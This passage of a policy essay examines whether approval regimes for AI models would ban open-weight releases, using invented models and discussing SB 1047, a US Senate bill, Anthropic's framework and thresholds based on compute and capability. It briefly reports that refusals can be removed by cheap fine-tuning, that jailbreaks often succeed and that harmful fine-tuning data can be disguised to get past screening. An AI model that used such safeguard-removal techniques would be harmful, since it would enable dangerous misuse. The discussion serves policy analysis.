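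Such a measurement is still only an estimate, because someone with more skill or money than the testers might get more out of the model. It can also become outdated. Suppose the invented Model B, which has no dangerous capability even after hostile fine-tuning, scores 40 on some scale of dangerous capability, and the reviewer's limit is 60. If better techniques add 5 points a year to what people can do with old weights, Model B will reach the limit in four years, but a single new technique that adds 25 points would put it over the limit immediately.

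A reviewer can allow for this by requiring a wider safety margin or by having testers use experimental techniques. For a closed model, the reviewer could also require new tests every year and withdraw approval if the results got worse. Withdrawing approval would come too late once the weights are public, so the reviewer has to set the right margin before release.

Premise 3 is partly right, because nobody can predict precisely what people will do with open weights or correct a mistaken approval by taking them back. These are reasons for a reviewer to demand more evidence and a wider margin, but they don't show that every model would fail. A small model far below the limit could pass even with a generous allowance for future techniques, while a model just below it might not.

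### How closed models compare

The safeguards on closed models fail too. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made them harder to get past, but attackers still succeed at a high rate. WXXI News adds that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence despite their guardrails. Open-weight models differ from closed ones in degree. A jailbreak of a closed model may work only on some requests, and may stop working when the developer changes the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model without refusals needs no jailbreaking skill, and the model keeps working.

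Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten training examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. He concludes that restricting open weights addresses only part of the problem and leaves the underlying weakness in place. That is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks closed models are immune, but a company that runs a fine-tuning service has options that the publisher of open weights lacks. It can screen the training examples, change how the fine-tuning works, or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that customers can disguise harmful examples to get them through the screening, but the company can close the service if too many succeed.

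Theft is potentially more serious because it would make a closed model much like an open one. The thief could remove the safeguards and share copies, and the developer could not get them back. Closed models are also more capable on average, which makes them attractive to steal. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights, but they cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A reviewer who approves a closed model because its developer can monitor and withdraw it should therefore ask how well the developer protects the weights.

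A developer can patch a model, ban its users and withdraw it only while the weights stay secret. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case from September 2026, in which people were found to have used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Because Claude is closed, Anthropic could detect the misuse, ban the accounts and strengthen the safeguards. These steps do not undo the help those users had already received, and a banned user can try again under another name or switch to a different model. But if they had been running an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would have had no accounts to ban and might never have learned of the misuse.

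A reviewer's decision to approve or refuse a model may depend on whether the developer keeps these powers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those models resemble the invented Model C, except that their danger was only suspected. A reviewer might likewise allow access to them through an API but refuse the release of their weights.

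## How the standard of approval decides the outcome

Premise 1 of the critics' argument is that a model passes only if someone shows that its misuse risk is acceptable. People who write rules for AI models mean very different things by "acceptable". Under the strictest definition, no model could pass, open or closed, while under the loosest, every model would pass, including one that helps people make weapons. The proposals that politicians and companies have written mostly avoid the strict extreme. Some would stop a developer from publishing the weights of Model C, the hypothetical frontier model with a dangerous capability, but not those of the harmless Model B.

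### Six possible standards

Suppose a developer applies to publish a model's weights. Any of these could be the standard of approval:

- Proof: the developer must prove that no catastrophic misuse can follow.
- Reasonable care: the developer must take the precautions that a sensible developer would take, and leave no unreasonable risk. "Reasonable assurance" is a slightly stricter relative, because careful work is not enough if the developer still can't vouch for the result.
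- Acceptable risk with safeguards counted: the reviewer estimates the risk from the model as people will be able to use it, and gives credit for safeguards that will still be working.
- Low marginal risk: the release must add little to what people can already do with existing models and other tools.
- Net benefit: the expected benefits must exceed the expected harms.
- Testing only: the developer must complete the tests, but no result can block the release.

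The table applies each standard to the three invented models. It assumes that the tests are accurate and that the reviewer examines Model A, although most thresholds would exempt it. In the last column, Model C's developer keeps the weights private and offers the model through an API.

| Standard | Model A, open | Model B, open | Model C, open | Model C, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
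| Reasonable care | Passes | Passes | Almost certainly fails | Probably passes |
| Safeguards counted | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes if the safeguards are strong |
| Low marginal risk | Passes | Passes | Depends on what people can already download | Passes if the safeguards are strong |
| Net benefit | Passes if it is any use | Probably passes | Disputed | Probably passes |
| Testing only | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

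If approval requires proof of safety, every model fails, even Model C behind an API, because nobody can prove that a jailbreak is impossible. Howard (2024) seems to have had a standard like this in mind when he repeated his point about guarantees in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, his objection to a California bill.

Reasonable care depends mainly on what the developer did. If the developers of Models A and B tested their models by training them to do harm, found no dangerous capability and left a margin for error, it is hard to see what more a reviewer could reasonably ask. Publishing Model C would be careless on almost any view, because its developer knows that the model can help with a serious attack and that its refusals will last only a few minutes once the weights are out.

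A reviewer who takes safeguards into account assesses the risk, regardless of how careful the developer was. Assessing the developer's care instead would usually lead to the same decision, but not if the developer tested a model competently and missed a dangerous capability that another team found the day before release.

If the standard is low marginal risk, whether Model C is approved depends on what other developers have already released. Model C adds a lot of risk if it is the first model of its kind that anyone can download, but much less if thousands of people already have a copy of an equally dangerous one.

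The net-benefit standard resembles Gary Marcus's 2023 proposal. The outcome for Model C depends on numbers that nobody knows, including the chance that publishing it would contribute to a catastrophe, which no one can currently estimate to within a factor of three. Suppose that publishing it would bring benefits worth $20 billion a year and that the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model passes if the annual chance is 1 in 1,000, because the expected harm is $10 billion a year, but fails if the chance is 1 in 300, because the expected harm rises to about $33 billion.

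The claim that no open-weight model could pass holds only if approval requires proof, and in that case openness isn't the reason for the refusal.

### Who has to prove it

Real tests leave some doubt, so a rule also has to settle who loses when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a reviewer has seen all the test results for Model B and thinks it 80 per cent likely that the model has no dangerous capability. If the developer must show this with 95 per cent confidence, the reviewer refuses approval. If the agency must instead show that the capability is more likely present than absent, the developer may publish, because the reviewer sees only a 20 per cent chance that it is present.

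A heavy burden on the developer hurts open models more than closed ones. A company that offers a model through an API can offset some of the doubt by promising to monitor its users and to withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A reviewer might therefore accept 80 per cent confidence for the API but insist on 95 per cent for the weights. If tests could never provide more than 90 per cent confidence, every open model would fail, including Model B. This is probably the best way for critics to defend the broad claim, because it requires only a fairly strict reviewer and fairly poor tests, not a demand for proof.

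In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose that developers open their models only when there is "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". This would put the burden on developers, but credible evidence is much less than proof, so an open model could still pass. They note that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they do not take this as evidence of safety. They argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake because nobody can recall the weights. Their stated aim is to make openness possible where people can manage the risks.

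### California's SB 1047

Howard was objecting to Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. The bill never created an approval regime in the strict sense. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to assess its own model and send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance no later than 30 days after the first release. It also forbade a developer to release a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and the Attorney General could sue over a violation. A cautious developer would therefore have had to ask itself, before release, the same question a reviewer would ask in an approval regime.

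Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, or comparably grave harm. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Model B took 3 × 10^25 operations, so the bill would not have covered it. A hypothetical larger version of Model B, just as harmless, shows how the standard worked.

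Legislators rewrote the standard repeatedly between April and August. The table compares three versions.

| | April 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer had to establish | That it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, or that safeguards left no unreasonable risk | The same, but with "reasonable assurance" in place of exclusion | Reasonable care, and no unreasonable risk |
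| Which copies a full shutdown had to reach | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Copies held by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator, except under standard licences | Copies the developer controls |
| When a fine-tuned copy became a new model | Never | After fine-tuning with more than 25 per cent of the original compute | After fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million |

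The April wording did not require proof, although it sounds close to doing so. To escape most of the bill's duties, a developer had to "reasonably" exclude the possibility that its model had or came close to having a hazardous capability, even after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring that capability out. In June the California Legislature adopted the phrase "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The larger Model B would have qualified under both versions if its tests were good.

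A committee of the California State Assembly then proposed dropping the exemption for models without a hazardous capability. According to a July summary by the law firm Foley (2024), the bill by then required developers to give reasonable assurance that they would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August, "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance". Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and favoured the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers cannot foresee every harm. The developer of the larger Model B could no longer claim an exemption, but could still have published the model, because a harmless model poses no unreasonable risk.

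Model C's developer would have had a much harder time. Under the final version of the bill, its tests had to cover modifications people might make after release, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. The developer therefore could not have relied on refusals that anyone can fine-tune away. The bill also listed four considerations for judging reasonable care, such as the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how it compared with those of similar developers. None of them concerned benefits, so the list would not have supported an argument that the model's benefits made its risk reasonable.

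The shutdown duty was potentially a more direct obstacle to open release, since no developer can switch off a file on a stranger's computer. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* replied that the duty applied only to copies in the company's possession, so it could still publish its weights. That interpretation was sensible, but the California Legislature's April text was less clear, because it defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy in the possession of "a person" without specifying whether this meant the developer or anyone at all. On the wider interpretation, Model C's developer could never have complied after publishing, but Model B's developer could have, because the duty ended once a developer had reasonably excluded a hazardous capability. By August legislators had settled the matter, and the developer of an open model needed only to be able to turn off the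 copies it controlled.

One worry about fine-tuned copies was that people who adapt open models would come under the law. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in open-source AI companies, wrote to Wiener in early August that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the bill. As passed, the bill placed its duties on developers, and someone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning did not count as a developer. Hardly any hobbyists or start-ups would have spent that much.

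The other worry was that the original developer would answer for what strangers did with its model. It would have, to some extent. The cheap modifications that remove refusals cost far less than $10 million, so responsibility for their consequences stayed with whoever trained the model. Calvin pointed to a limit on this. If an attacker could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch, the developer had not "materially enabled" the harm and would not be liable. (On a literal reading, the final definition of a fine-tuned derivative seems to include only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out exactly the copies that people alter on a laptop. This was probably a drafting slip, and the original model could still have materially enabled the harm.)

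So the bill would have exposed developers to serious legal trouble for publishing a model like C, but left them free to publish a harmless one. A commenter on *Guide to SB 1047* feared that the bill might make "competent jailbreakable models essentially illegal", because so much software is insecure that a decent coding model could cause $500 million of damage. If that is right, a large share of future frontier models would resemble Model C. But closed models can be jailbroken too, so the commenter's worry was about capable models in general.

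The Senate passed the bill 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, so no court had to decide how much risk was unreasonable.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote a very different bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The Energy Department would run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nobody could deploy such a model without taking part and handing over the code, training data, weights and other materials on request. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

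Publishing weights counts as deployment under the bill, which defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system".

But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet. The department would attack each model with techniques at least as good as those it expects from real attackers, then give the developer a formal report on the risks. Even if the department reported that Model C was dangerous, the developer could publish the weights the next day. Premise 1 is false of this bill because nobody has to show that the risk is acceptable. Handing over the weights, one of the bill's most intrusive requirements, would burden an open developer less than a closed one.

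Two features of the bill could still cause problems for open models. It does not specify when a developer has participated enough to deploy, so a slow department could hold up a release, much as European officials held up genetically modified crops. It also counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered model for commercial use as a developer, without defining "substantially". A small company that adapted Model C and published the result might therefore have to join the programme or face the daily fine, a problem SB 1047 avoided with its $10 million threshold.

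The bill could also lead to an approval regime later. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing requirements and certification procedures. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) concluded that the bill gives the department no power to regulate AI developers. But it called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the duty to provide information and the penalty, and predicted that it would turn into active regulation. That may be right, but Congress would have to pass another law first, and critics can't yet know what standard that law would set.

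Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 on 29 September 2025, and it has passed neither chamber. In June 2026, wtfvote.us's page on the bill showed no action since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The Lobby News's page lists hearings in the Homeland Security Committee, although the bill's official text names Commerce.

### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

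Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) is a proposal for governing the most capable models. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results and hire an independent evaluator to review them.

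Anthropic offers lawmakers several ways to give an agency power over dangerous models. The agency could act if a developer skipped the required reports or used a poor evaluator. It could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the developer's models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm "even taking active safeguards into account". This last condition is the third of the six standards, with safeguards counted.

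The framework's wording treats open and closed models alike. Its section on developers' duties does not mention open weights, and one of the suggested safeguards against overreach would require the agency to hold all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards. An agency bound by that safeguard could not refuse a model merely because its developer wanted to publish the weights.

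Yet the rule would burden open release more. Suppose two companies have trained identical copies of Model C. One offers it through an API, with filters on every request, staff who look for misuse and the power to ban accounts. The evaluator finds that the model alone could help someone make a pathogen, but that these protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The other company publishes the weights, so it can't keep these protections in place. Applying the same standard, the evaluator finds a significant risk, and the agency can act.

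Model B still passes. The phrase about active safeguards gives the developer of a dangerous model a way to defend it, but doesn't require every model to have safeguards. The evaluator would first test Model B without safeguards and find no dangerous capability, so there would be no significant risk for a safeguard to reduce. Model B exceeds the compute threshold, so a large company that published it would have to do the tests and paperwork, but the agency would have no grounds to object to a properly tested release.

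The burden of proof is also lighter than premise 1 implies, because someone has to find that the model is dangerous, rather than show that it isn't. Under another of the suggested safeguards, the agency could act only on one of the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. If the developer's assessment and a competent evaluation both ended in honest doubt, neither would have found a significant risk, and the developer could go ahead.

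The possible remedies suit closed models better. The agency could impose fines, ban the developer from deploying further covered models until it corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. Restricting access achieves little once thousands of people have copies of the weights. A company that had published Model C couldn't recall the weights and may have no way to correct the violation, so the ban on further models might never end unless the agency accepted some other remedy. Few companies of that size would take the risk, so the rule could deter them from publishing even if no official ever blocked a release.

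Some other passages seem to have been written with closed models in mind. Developers would have to report unauthorised, malicious modification of a covered model's weights within 15 days of discovering it. That makes sense when an intruder alters weights on a company's servers. But if a published model's licence forbade malicious changes, its developer might have to report every altered copy it found on Hugging Face. Anthropic writes that a model is "not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied", which is true of Model C but not of Model B.

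Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a rule that burdens open release more might benefit it commercially. That is a good reason to read the wording closely, but it doesn't show that the wording is wrong, since the two copies of Model C would differ in risk.

### How to measure marginal risk

The fourth standard needs a way to work out how much risk a release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for any particular kind of misuse:

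1. Describe the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk already exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The steps can lead to opposite conclusions for different harms. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples, one of which was sexual images of real people made without their consent. People were making such images with Photoshop long before open image models existed, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000. But open models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and anyone could then use the fine-tuned model without much skill. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop,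 so stopping their spread was generally not feasible. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk.

Their other example was software that finds security weaknesses automatically. Attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use them too, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models to find weaknesses automatically. They judged the marginal risk low. They also stated their assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

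That assumption looks doubtful now. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that in 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview discovered thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. This is a company's account of its own closed model, and defenders can use such discoveries to fix their software. But a reviewer considering an open model with similar abilities would have to work through the six steps again rather than rely on the answer from 2024.

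Kapoor and colleagues also applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They considered the studies insufficient to show that open models increase the risk, but did not call them flawed.

The method isn't enough on its own to decide an application. Its inventors acknowledge that it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and that it leaves out harms nobody has thought of. A reviewer who used it as a standard of approval would also have to decide how much added risk is too much.

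### What the US Commerce Department concluded

NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, compared open models with existing technology in this way in its July 2024 report. It considered three options for the government: restricting the publication of some weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and leaving open models alone or even promoting them.

NTIA thought restrictions might make biological weapons harder to develop and slow rival countries. But they would also hinder research, including safety research, and might push investment and talent abroad. They could also easily miss their target, because the models people use to make abusive sexual images are far smaller than those the report was about, and a rule for large models would not apply to them. NTIA expected narrower restrictions to have smaller drawbacks. Monitoring would give the government time to learn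 but would be expensive. Leaving open models alone would make it harder for officials to see new dangers coming.

The report recommended monitoring and no immediate restrictions on open weights, but left open the possibility of restrictions later. Because it also found the evidence thin, this in effect placed the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. A reviewer who applied premise 1 to the same evidence would have refused to approve the most capable models.

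### Whether each release raises the baseline for the next

A standard of low marginal risk is awkward because each published model adds to what people can already do, and the next applicant only has to show that its own model adds little beyond that.

Take the scale of dangerous capability on which Model B scored 40 and the reviewer's limit was 60. Suppose the reviewer drops the limit and instead approves any model that scores no more than 5 points above the best model already available. If the best available model scores 40, developers can publish models scoring 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65, one after another, without breaking the rule. The public then has a model above the original limit, which the reviewer would have refused if it had come first.

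A defender of the marginal standard can reply that this accurately describes what a refusal achieves. When anyone can download a model that scores 60, refusing one that scores 61 protects hardly anybody. NTIA similarly argues that if other countries don't restrict weights, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. But refusing a second dangerous model may still protect people if it is cheaper to run or easier to use than the first, or if hosting platforms have deleted the first.

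A reviewer can also compare every application with a fixed baseline, as Kapoor and colleagues allow. Their second step is to assess the risk without open models, so earlier open releases would not count. They say an assessment may also use other baselines, even hypothetical ones, such as offering the same model through an API. NTIA's baseline included open models already in circulation, which makes it more vulnerable to the objection.

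California's legislators set part of the baseline in SB 1047. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than covered models and their derivatives. Model C's developer could therefore have cited a textbook with the same instructions, but not a rival's large model.

A fixed baseline also has a drawback. If a foreign company published a model as dangerous as Model C, the reviewer would still have to refuse Model C and its successors, even though the refusals would achieve less and less. A compromise would be to keep the 5-point rule and add a ceiling of 60. In the example, the reviewer would then approve the first four models and refuse the fifth.

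Defences change as well, which is why Kapoor and colleagues included them. If software companies fix the weaknesses that today's best models can find, an open model with the same abilities may do much less damage in two years. But Anthropic warns that the most important protections against biological weapons, such as disease surveillance and stockpiles, take years to build. A reviewer could therefore adjust the baseline for cyberattacks as defences improve, but keep it fixed for biological weapons until those protections exist.

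## Whether high thresholds spare most open models

An approval standard, however strict, applies only to the models a regime covers, and most proposals would cover very few. Defenders of approval regimes can therefore answer the critics without settling on a standard. If a regime reviews only the few most capable models, the developers of nearly all open models never have to apply, and the critics' first premise is false for those models.

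Some open developers want exactly this. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, quotes a news report about a June meeting on the US government's new review programme. A representative of Reflection AI, an American company that plans to publish open models, asked there for exemptions based on capability. (Nathan Lambert used to build open models at the research institute Ai2 and writes a newsletter about them.)

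The figures support the reply. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, found that almost half of the models trained with more than 10^23 operations had downloadable weights. Most of those open models used between 10^23 and 10^24 operations. SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 was at least a hundred times what those models used, and the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's framework is at least ten times as much. Some of the companies that could train models above such a threshold don't want to release them openly anyway. OpenAI and Google release families of open models but keep their most capable systems closed, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

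Under a high threshold, a hospital that adapts a small open model to summarise patient notes would never deal with the reviewer, and neither would the developer who published the model. This is a good argument against the claim that an approval regime bans open models in general. Whether it continues to hold depends on what the threshold measures and whether the threshold changes.

### What a threshold can measure

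Training compute is the easiest to use, because a developer has to reserve the machines in advance and so knows early whether its model will exceed the limit. The EU's AI Act relies on this. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. The developer has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office and can argue that its model is an exception. (The Act imposes extra duties on these models but does not require approval.)

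Compute is a flawed basis for a threshold because two models trained with the same amount can have very different abilities. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to its open model GLM-5.2. According to the company, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the new model has the same base as the old one and "every gain comes from post-training", the further training that follows the main run. A rule that counted only the main run would treat the two models the same. Yet Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working one-click attacks for about $1,000 each. A compute threshold can also cover models that can't do anything dangerous, such as the invented Model B, which took 3 × 10^25 operations to train.

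A threshold based on revenue or spending spares universities, hobbyists and young companies, whatever they build. A rich company can't escape it by training more efficiently, but a company with little money can still produce a very capable model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, called it the strongest open model ever. According to the newsletter, Chinese developers have raised orders of magnitude less capital than their American rivals. Publishers of open weights may also earn less from each model, since other companies can host it and sell access. If a large company and a start-up published identical copies of Model C, a revenue threshold might cover only the large company's copy.

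Measured capability is closest to what a reviewer cares about, and Sam Altman preferred it in 2023. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs a review, so even exempt developers have to do some of the work. Test results also conflict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on two kinds of cyberattack exercise in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. If the threshold were set at the level of Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 would need a review based on the short tasks but not based on the simulated attack.

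### How many open models exceed the compute thresholds

Exact counts are hard to get because many developers don't disclose their training compute. Epoch AI estimates it from other evidence, sometimes from how well the model performs. An older count listed 33 models, open and closed combined, trained with at least 10^25 operations. At least one open model exceeds that level. Meta says Llama 3.1 405B, published in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train.

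More recent open models have needed less. The table gives Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates for four leading open models and two closed ones. The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score.

| Model | Weights | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
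| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149 |

None of the four open models reaches 10^25, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls short by only 3 per cent. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and came out after these estimates, may well exceed it. There may be no open models above 10^26. A regime that used either threshold today would cover at most a few open models.

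The exemption is fortunate for open developers, but it also reflects a flaw in using training compute to measure capability. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered GPT-4 in 2023 but would exempt all four open models in the table, which score 15 to 23 points higher than GPT-4. If the speculative estimate of Grok 4's training compute is about right, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with less than one eightieth of the compute.

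### One per cent of releases and all of the open frontier

Suppose developers want to release 1,000 open models in a year, the threshold covers 10 of them, and the reviewer refuses all 10. The regime would block 1 per cent of open releases, but if those 10 were the most capable, it would also block the entire open frontier.

Both percentages are correct, so each side can quote the one that supports its case. But the first depends heavily on what counts as a release. If every adapted copy on Hugging Face counts, 10 refusals out of two million come to 0.0005 per cent, even though people lose the same 10 models. A fairer measure might weight each model by how much people would have used it. If the 10 refused models would have attracted 70 per cent of all downloads, a regime that spared 99 per cent of models would still have kept people from most of what they wanted.

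The regime bans the 10 models but not the other 990, so the claim that it bans open-weight models is true only of some of them.

Another assumption in the example is that every covered model fails. If six of the 10 resembled Model B, and the reviewer accepted evidence that they had no dangerous capability, only four would fail, and the year's best open model might be among the six that passed.

### How long a fixed capability line would spare open models

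Open models improve, so a capability threshold that exempts all of them this year may not do so next year. How long the exemption lasts depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Suppose a government had set a permanent approval threshold on 18 November 2025 at the level of the world's best model. That model was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that day and which scores 153.1 in the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index. The best open model at the time, Kimi K2 Thinking, scores 146.1, so the rule would have covered no open models. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, scores 152.0, just below the threshold. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced a month later, scores 157.3, so the leading open models would have been exempt for about eight months.

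Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were on average only four months behind. The difference comes mostly from what counts as catching up. For each day from January to late May, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times with resampled results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. By the 5 per cent test, GLM-5.2 had probably caught up with Gemini 3 Pro in June, and Kimi K2.6 may have done so in April. A government that set a fixed threshold would also have to choose between these tests.

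GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out a month apart, but they were not equally close to the frontier.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 16 June 2026 | 16 July 2026 |
| ECI | 152.0 | 157.3 |
| First closed model to score at least as high | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 |
| Lag | 6.9 months | 4.4 months |
| Points below the best closed model that day | 10.5 | 5.2 |

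Other measures give a similar range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis. AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but well short of the strongest closed American models. By October 2026 the leading open model was GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI placed 6 to 7 months behind on an index of cyber skills.

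It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures suggest that it is, at least for cyber, but Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months this year. The true lag may also be longer than public scores suggest, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

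Even the longest of these estimates is under a year, so they do little to support the reply if the threshold is fixed. An August 2025 study by Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A fixed threshold that covers 10 open models in its first year could therefore cover hundreds a few years later, including some that run on a gaming PC.

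### Cheaper training and compute thresholds

With a compute threshold the problem is different, because dangerous models can drop below it. Moonshot claims that better architecture, data and training methods made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which it had released a year earlier. That is one company's figure for its own product, but it is useful for an illustration. Model C, the invented frontier model with a dangerous capability, took 3 × 10^26 operations. If efficiency improved 2.5-fold every year, the compute needed to build an equally dangerous model would fall like this:

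| Years after Model C | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^24 |

After two years, a developer could publish a model as dangerous as Model C without coming near a threshold of 10^26. After four years, such a model would also fall below a threshold of 10^25. Interconnects points out that copying a known approach costs less than inventing the next one, so catching up may be even cheaper.

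Meanwhile the biggest developers keep using more compute to train their models. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated took over 10^26 operations to train. If trends continue, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed compute threshold would therefore cover more and more models, but it would still miss some dangerous ones. Lowering it to catch those would also cover many harmless models like Model B, and eventually Model A.

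### What happens if the line rises with the frontier

A government could keep the number of covered models small by tying the threshold to the best current model. For example, it could cover models scoring within 8 points of the best, the average gap Epoch found between open and closed models. In Epoch's September data, the best model on 16 July 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, so the threshold would have been 154.5. That would have covered Kimi K3 but exempted GLM-5.2.

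But Kimi K3 would not have been covered for long. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would take about eleven weeks to gain the 2.8 points needed to raise the threshold above Kimi K3, and Moonshot could then publish the model without a review. Even an open model that equalled the best closed one would wait only about seven months. No model would be banned permanently, so the reply that high thresholds spare most open models would remain valid in later years.

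The drawback of a moving line is that a model doesn't become less dangerous because a better one exists. If a model scoring 157 were capable enough to help someone make a pathogen, anyone could download one after eleven weeks. The wait may help against cyberattacks, because AISI expects defenders to use it to prepare with the best closed models. Defences against biological weapons take years to build, so a wait of a few months would help very little. A moving line therefore suits a regime meant to delay the spread of new abilities, but keeping a particular ability out of circulation requires a fixed one.

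Officials also have to raise the threshold as models improve, and Lambert expects them to do so much more slowly for open models than for closed ones. He writes that closed models are easier to secure and that their makers have better lobbyists. If the threshold started 8 points below the frontier and rose by 7 points a year while the frontier rose by 14, it would be 15 points behind after one year and 22 after two. Officials could also lower the threshold.

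### Lambert's forecast

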